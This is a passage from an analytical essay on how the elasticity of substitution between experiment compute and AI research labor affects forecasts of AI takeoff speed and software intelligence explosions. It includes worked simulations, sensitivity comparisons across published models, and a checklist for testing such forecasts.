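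AI research has the same problem in two forms. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run much shorter. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating it and learn from each other's results.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research effort equals the available research inputs or the amount this technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. The elasticity of substitution between the two is zero at any moment, but better technology raises how much can be absorbed.

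He distinguishes three cases. The table illustrates them with a simplified version of the growth law in which β = 0.3, research inputs grow in proportion to S, and the limit binds from the start and grows as S^p.

| How the limit on parallel work rises | p | Growth rate when S = 100 (start = 1) | Growth rate when S = 10,000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | 1 or more | 25 | about 630 | Explosion, as in the usual models |
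| More slowly than research inputs, but fast enough to outpace rising difficulty | 0.6 | 4 | 16 | Slower explosion |
| Just fast enough to offset rising difficulty | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | Steady exponential growth |

If p were below 0.3 in this version, the growth rate would fall. If growth is steady, automation can still raise the growth rate once, by adding researchers up to the limit on how many can usefully work together. Trammell expects this increase to be large, because copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share code and results instantly. After that, the limit would again grow only as fast as coordination improves.

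Nobody has measured how fast the limit on parallel work rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and recording the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far the limit moves. The experiment would also need to vary the number of chips, because otherwise a limit on parallel work could look like a low σ between labor and compute.

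*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers a minimum time for producing each new generation of AI. With such a minimum, acceleration has to end. The growth rate climbs from the pace set by human researchers to a much faster one set by machines, then stays there until software approaches its limits. During the climb, an observer could easily extrapolate the acceleration too far.

### How acceleration can begin late

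Trammell's slower explosion shows that progress can keep accelerating even when inputs are strict complements at every moment, as long as the scarce input or the limit on using it keeps growing. The same is true in Tadepalli's model, where progress can explode because the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking.

The weight on compute, α, could similarly shrink as AI researchers discover methods that need fewer experiments. The maximum speed, α^(1/ρ), would then rise over time. With ρ = −0.4 and β = 0.3, acceleration could last if α fell by more than about 8 percent with each doubling of software efficiency, even with σ constant at 0.71.

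If σ rises, whether progress accelerates depends on whether σ rises quickly enough to keep up with labor. The table shows the lowest values of σ at which progress accelerates after labor has grown by a given factor, with α = 0.5 at the base date and β = 0.3.

| Labor relative to the base date | ρ must be above | σ must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | −0.37 | 0.73 |
| 100 times | −0.18 | 0.84 |
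| 1,000 times | −0.12 | 0.89 |
| 1,000,000 times | −0.06 | 0.94 |

Raising ρ from −0.4 to −0.1 would thus restart acceleration with a thousand times the labor, but not with a million times. If σ stays below some fixed value less than 1, acceleration eventually ends unless experiments come to need less compute or the weight on compute falls.

Jones's formula with adaptable methods shows how acceleration could start late without the false jump that changing ρ produces. Suppose AI multiplies a company's labor by 100 while its methods still suit the original staff. With ρ = −0.4, the pace of research jumps at once, but one percent more labor adds only 0.14 percent to research input. That is less than β, so software progress then starts to slow. Extra labor becomes more useful as the company reorganizes. Once its methods suit about an eighth of its present labor, one percent more labor adds over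 0.3 percent, and progress can sustain its own acceleration. After a full reorganization, it adds 0.5 percent.

The reorganization also raises the pace of progress directly. An observer could mistake this for AI improving itself ever faster, but this increase would end once the methods had caught up. An observer could also measure a total elasticity of 0.84 soon after the AI workforce arrived and wrongly conclude that progress would fizzle out, even though the same company would have a total elasticity of 1.20 after reorganizing.

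Acceleration might not last if labor then grew so quickly that the company's methods fell behind again. In Jones's formula, acceleration continues if the methods follow labor with a fixed lag, but the lag limits how sharply progress can accelerate. With these parameter values and a six-month lag, the growth rate eventually takes about six to eight months to double, depending on whether the methods close the gap gradually or always trail labor by exactly six months. Without a lag, the same values would make software efficiency infinite in a finite time.

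## Measuring how much takeoff speed depends on the choice

A small simulation shows how much the elasticity of substitution can change a forecast. It is an illustration, not a prediction. Suppose AI does all the research work, experiment compute stays fixed, and cognitive labor grows in proportion to software efficiency, S. Let F(S) be the output of the CES formula when K = 1 and L = S. The growth rate of S is then S^(−β) × F(S), so the time S takes to grow from 1 to some larger value G is

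T = ∫ S^β / F(S) d(ln S), from S = 1 to S = G

One unit of time is the inverse of the initial growth rate. The table uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.4.

| ρ | σ | Time for S to grow 10-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 11 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 12 | 20 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 22 | 50 |
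| −1 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 49 | 125 |

The value of ρ has little effect on how long the first tenfold gain takes. Lowering ρ from 0 to −0.4 makes the first hundredfold gain take about 40 percent longer, but it makes the 100,000-fold gain take seven times as long.

The elasticity matters little at first because every CES curve with the same α has the same height and the same slope at the base date. The curves differ only in how they bend. While labor is close to its starting level, the logarithm of research input is approximately

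ln F ≈ (1 − α) ln L + ½ρα(1 − α)(ln L)²

Only the second term contains ρ. It grows with the square of ln L, so it is four times as large after a hundredfold increase in labor as after a tenfold increase. At ρ = −0.4, research is 23 percent slower than under Cobb-Douglas after a tenfold increase in labor, and 61 percent slower after a hundredfold increase.

At ρ = −0.4, the last tenfold gain also takes most of the time, 28 of the 50 units, because research input is close to its ceiling while the difficulty keeps rising. Under Cobb-Douglas, it takes less than one unit.

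### Changing ρ partway through

If ρ rises from −0.4 to −0.1 once software has improved 100-fold, a 100,000-fold gain takes about 12 units of time instead of 50. If ρ rises only after a 10,000-fold gain, the total is 25. The late rise still halves the total because, with ρ fixed at −0.4, the last tenfold gain takes more than half the time.

However, these figures include the false jump described earlier, which occurs because changing ρ without resetting the baseline immediately speeds up research. The next table separates the effect of this jump from the effect of the change in elasticity. The last row uses Jones's formula, in which ρ stays at −0.4 and the company reorganizes its methods once, to suit the labor it has at that moment.

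| What changes | Total time if the change comes after a 100-fold gain | After a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| ρ rises to −0.1 and the pace jumps | 12 | 25 |
| ρ rises to −0.1 and the baseline is reset, so the pace doesn't jump | 41 | 50 |
| The company reorganizes once | 12 | 23 |

Most of the time saved comes from the jump. Without it, raising ρ after a 100-fold gain saves 9 units of time rather than 38, and raising it after a 10,000-fold gain saves almost nothing. By then the weight on compute has risen from 0.5 to 0.98, so extra labor has little effect even at a much higher elasticity.

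The jump is sometimes correct. The last row gives similar totals because a full reorganization would raise the pace of research, by a factor of 2.6 in the first case and 19 in the second. A forecaster who reports only that "ρ rises after six months" omits the most important number, how much faster research goes on the day of the change.

### When hardware keeps growing

Fixed compute makes ρ look more important than it would be in a world where companies keep buying chips. Suppose the chips that run experiments and the chips that run AI researchers both grow at a continuous rate g. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles research input, whatever the value of ρ. The same total amount of research then takes

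ln(1 + gT)/g

units of time, where T is the time with fixed chips. The logarithm shrinks long delays much more than short ones.

The table converts the illustration into years by assuming, as METR's timelines note does, that software efficiency initially rises fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold a year.

| ρ | σ | Years to 100-fold, fixed chips | Years to 100-fold, growing chips | Years to 100,000-fold, fixed chips | Years to 100,000-fold, growing chips |
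|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 13 | 2.7 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 31 | 3.6 |

Lowering ρ from 0 to −0.4 about doubles the time to a 100,000-fold gain if the chip supply grows, and multiplies it by seven if the supply is fixed. No company would keep the same chips for 31 years, so the 31-year figure mainly shows that software progress stalls without more hardware.

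This largely explains why the results of some published models barely change when their substitution parameters do. In Thomas Kwa's sensitivity analysis for METR, changing the weight on labor hardly affects the date at which AI can do 99 percent of AI research. Kwa attributes this to labor and compute both growing fast. If each has grown a hundredfold, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives the same result however it divides the weight between them.

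Kwa's date depends much more on two other parameters, the difficulty exponent β and the effective compute needed to automate more tasks. Neither alone pushes the median date past 2036 unless it takes an extreme value. Setting β to 0.9 gives 2034, and the slower automation curve gives 2036 only if going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes a 37-fold gain in efficiency.

Kwa set ρ to 0 in every run. In the LessWrong discussion of METR's note, a commenter generalized the model to include bottlenecks and found that this delayed automation by perhaps two years. They had expected bottlenecks to be crucial, as economists generally do, but found that the shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute drove the result. One of the AI Futures Model's developers accepted Cobb-Douglas as a reasonable approximation for Kwa's model, but not for the AI Futures Model. The latter allows AI to take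 over all coding, so the ratio of labor to compute can change by far more than the 10- to 100-fold in Kwa's runs.

The Full Takeoff Model also has growing hardware. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, ranks its parameters by how much each one changes takeoff speed when it moves from a conservative to an aggressive value. The ranking is:

1. The compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
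2. The gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do all of them.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How far the cognitive tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run.

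The sixth parameter describes substitution between tasks, but none of the seven describes how much a shortage of experiment compute holds back software research.

Davidson's other results put a rough limit on how much any bottleneck could matter in this model. At his best-guess values, takeoff lasts about 5 years. It would last about 12 years if AI contributed nothing to research or the economy and people kept increasing their investment. So even a bottleneck that made AI labor useless would make takeoff only about 2.5 times as long, because companies would still buy more chips and hire more researchers.

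By contrast, the second parameter changes how far AI has to improve. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective training compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, but he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. A substitution parameter is unlikely to rank above one with so wide a range, because rankings of this kind reflect how uncertain the forecaster is about each parameter as well as how much it affects the model's results.

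Davidson's measure of takeoff also stops just when a shortage of experiments would start to matter most. It covers the time from 20 to 100 percent automation, but AI labor becomes abundant only after that. He expects the next stage, from AI that matches human professionals to superintelligence, to take less than a year, but says expensive experiments could help slow it down, so a ranking for that stage could look quite different.

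Epoch AI, which programmed the model, calls the exercise a superficial sensitivity analysis. It changes one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their best-guess values, so it can't show whether a bottleneck matters more when, for example, the returns to research are poor. In the fixed-compute illustration, a bottleneck does matter more when returns are poorer. Going from ρ = 0 to ρ = −0.4 makes the 100,000-fold gain take about 5 times as long if β is 0.3 and about 11 times as long if β is 0.5.

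Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a similar ranking for GATE, but the model's online version lets users run the test themselves by changing how strongly AI and human inputs complement each other. Changes within the permitted range can greatly affect the economic results. At 90 percent automation, with workers free to move between tasks, unlimited AI labor could raise the total labor input 16-fold at the lowest permitted ρ (−5, or σ = 0.17) and a millionfold at the highest (−0.2, or σ = 0.83).

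The effect on software would be much smaller. Even if research spending rose in full proportion to the labor input, GATE's default exponent of 0.14 would turn that 60,000-fold difference into software progress less than five times as fast. GATE's users could thus find that ρ matters much more for economic growth than for AI progress.

In the AI Futures Model, the one-year delay from adding experiment compute was one part of a larger revision. With median parameters, the forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the AI Futures Project attributes the change to four causes:

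| Cause | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can replace coders | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can do | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |

The last row compares a model in which compute for experiments doesn't matter with one in which it does. Changing ρ within the newer model is a smaller step, so it would probably move the date by less than a year.

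### After AI takes over the research

Substitution can affect takeoff speed more once AI can replace a company's coders. In the AI Futures Model, the time from that point to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. It also depends on the two judgments that set ρ: how much losing compute would slow research, and how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor. The latter matters mainly because the forecasters are so unsure about it.

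Changing either judgment also changes α, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of ρ. The table shows what the forecasters' full range for the second judgment implies for experiments when compute is fixed.

| Pace with unlimited coding labor | Experiment throughput with 1,000 times the coding labor | With 1,000,000 times the coding labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 201 | 3.1 | 7.8 |

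The pace with unlimited labor varies a hundredfold, but a thousandfold increase in labor never raises throughput by a factor of more than about 3. Taste has more influence on the final stage, as expected, because it multiplies throughput directly and has no such ceiling. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that better coding matters less as a company runs short of compute for experiments.

Whether better taste alone would make progress accelerate varies between simulations. With Lifland's original parameters, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 percent longer than the last in the median case, but the doublings would get shorter in 38 percent of simulations. The AI Futures Project reports that very fast and very slow takeoffs are both less likely in its model than in the earlier one, which had no growth in compute, and it attributes the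 difference to compute growth.

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion are the most sensitive to ρ because they hold hardware fixed. In Forethought's note, Davidson regards values between −0.2 and 0 as nearly equivalent until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but in the illustration their results diverge earlier. Between ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2, the time to a 100-fold gain differs by less than a fifth, but the time to a 10,000-fold gain differs by a factor of two.

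That matters for the event Davidson wants to forecast. He defines a software intelligence explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in less than a year with no new hardware, and in Forethought's note he tentatively gives it a 10 to 40 percent chance. The illustration shows how much depends on ρ. If software would otherwise improve fivefold a year, the AI workforce must initially speed up research by these factors for the gain to fit into one year:

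| ρ | σ | Initial speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.2 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.0 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 13 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 31 |

Davidson and Houlden's median for the initial speed-up is 8. With that value, the explosion meets the definition at ρ = −0.1 but not at ρ = −0.2. Davidson's most likely range for ρ includes values that give both outcomes, and the width of that range alone could explain much of the spread in his probability.

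Davidson and Houlden's report gives a 60 percent chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and a 20 percent chance of at least ten. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40 and 10 percent. The forecast of ten years of progress is much more sensitive to the choice of ρ. Davidson and Houlden count a tenfold gain in effective compute as one year of progress, so three years is a thousandfold gain and ten years is a ten-billion-fold gain. In the illustration, changing ρ from 0 to −0.2 increases the time needed for the thousandfold gain from 5.0 to 7.2 units, and the time needed for the ten-billion-fold gain from 9 to about 870.

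Their model uses different values for research difficulty and makes returns decline over time, so these numbers don't apply to it directly. But the difference is so large that a reader who doubts Cobb-Douglas should lower the chance of ten years much more than the chance of three.

Whitfill and Wu's claim that the elasticity is a central determinant of whether an intelligence explosion is plausible is compatible with Kwa's finding that the balance between labor and compute hardly matters, because they study different questions. Whitfill and Wu ask whether progress accelerates without limit on fixed hardware, and over an unlimited range of labor even a σ of 0.99 behaves very differently from a σ of 1. Kwa asks when AI will automate research while chips and staff keep growing and the ratio between labor and compute changes at most a hundredfold. Before citing one result against the other, a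 forecaster needs to specify how hardware changes, which outcome they are predicting, and how far labor outgrows compute before that outcome occurs.

### Testing a forecast

Anyone can run these tests on the published models. Epoch AI's public code repository, *Full Takeoff Model*, includes instructions for copying the input spreadsheet, changing its values and rerunning the model. The AI Futures Model has an interactive website. The following steps are a useful test for a forecast that depends on substitution between compute and labor.

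1. Start every run on the same date, with the same pace of research. A natural choice is the date when AI takes over all research work. Otherwise, changing ρ also changes how much the arrival of the AI workforce speeds up research. With the 231-fold increase in labor that Davidson and Houlden assume, the initial speed-up is 15 at ρ = 0 and 7.5 at ρ = −0.2, and every later milestone then takes twice as long for a reason unrelated to what happens afterwards.

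2. State the date to which α applies. If compute had a weight of 0.5 when people did the research, and ρ is −0.2, its weight is about 0.75 after that 231-fold increase. The 100,000-fold gain then takes 79 units rather than 20, even with the starting pace held fixed. Both runs have ρ = −0.2 and "α = 0.5", so a reader who saw only those two numbers couldn't tell them apart.

3. Vary ρ while holding α constant. A reasonable set is 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4 (σ = 1, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.71), with a positive value added if the forecaster thinks labor and compute may be substitutes.

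4. Vary α while holding ρ constant. At ρ = −0.4, moving α from 0.3 to 0.7 lengthens the first 100-fold gain from 3.2 to 7.8 units, and the 100,000-fold gain from 17 to 107. For the early milestone this is a much bigger effect than going from ρ = 0 to ρ = −0.4, so a forecast of the first year of takeoff may gain more from a better estimate of α. Companies could also supply one more easily, since α is tied to their present spending and ρ isn't.

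5. Vary the timing of any change in substitution, for example after a 100-fold and a 10,000-fold gain. Run each case with and without a jump in the pace, and report the size of the jump. If the forecast moves only when the pace jumps, the assumption that needs evidence is the benefit of reorganizing, not the new value of ρ.

6. Repeat the runs with growing hardware, and with experiments that need less compute as software improves. If experiments become cheaper in full proportion to S, the 100,000-fold gain takes 1.7 units in the illustration at any ρ. A forecaster who considers this plausible should study the cost of experiments before trying to estimate ρ more precisely.

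7. Report at least one early and one late milestone, along with how much labor has grown relative to compute at each. A single date for superintelligence can hide the fact that two forecasters agree about the first year and disagree only about what follows. The ratio of labor to compute also shows how far the forecast extrapolates beyond the data used to estimate ρ.

8. Finally, vary the parameters together, using plausible combinations. The AI Futures Project builds in a correlation between how fast AI's coding improves and how fast its research taste improves, and its simulations with early coding automation tend to have faster takeoffs. Beliefs about substitution may be linked in the same way. Someone who thinks small experiments are very informative has a reason to choose a higher ρ, a lower α and a faster fall in the cost of experiments, and changing only one of these would understate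 how much that belief matters.
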